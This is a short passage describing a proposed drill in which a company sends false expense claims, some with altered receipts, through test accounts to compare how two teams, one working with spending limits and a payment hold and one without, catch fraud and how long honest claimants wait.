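A company could test this with a drill, sending several hundred false claims through test accounts on an ordinary working day. Thirty of the claims would include altered receipts, and all the payments would be blocked later in the process. One team would work with the limits and the hold, and another without them. The company would compare how many altered receipts each team approved, how long honest claimants waited, and whether anyone found a way around the rules. Thirty items per team would reveal only a large difference, but the design should produce one if it works as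 intended.
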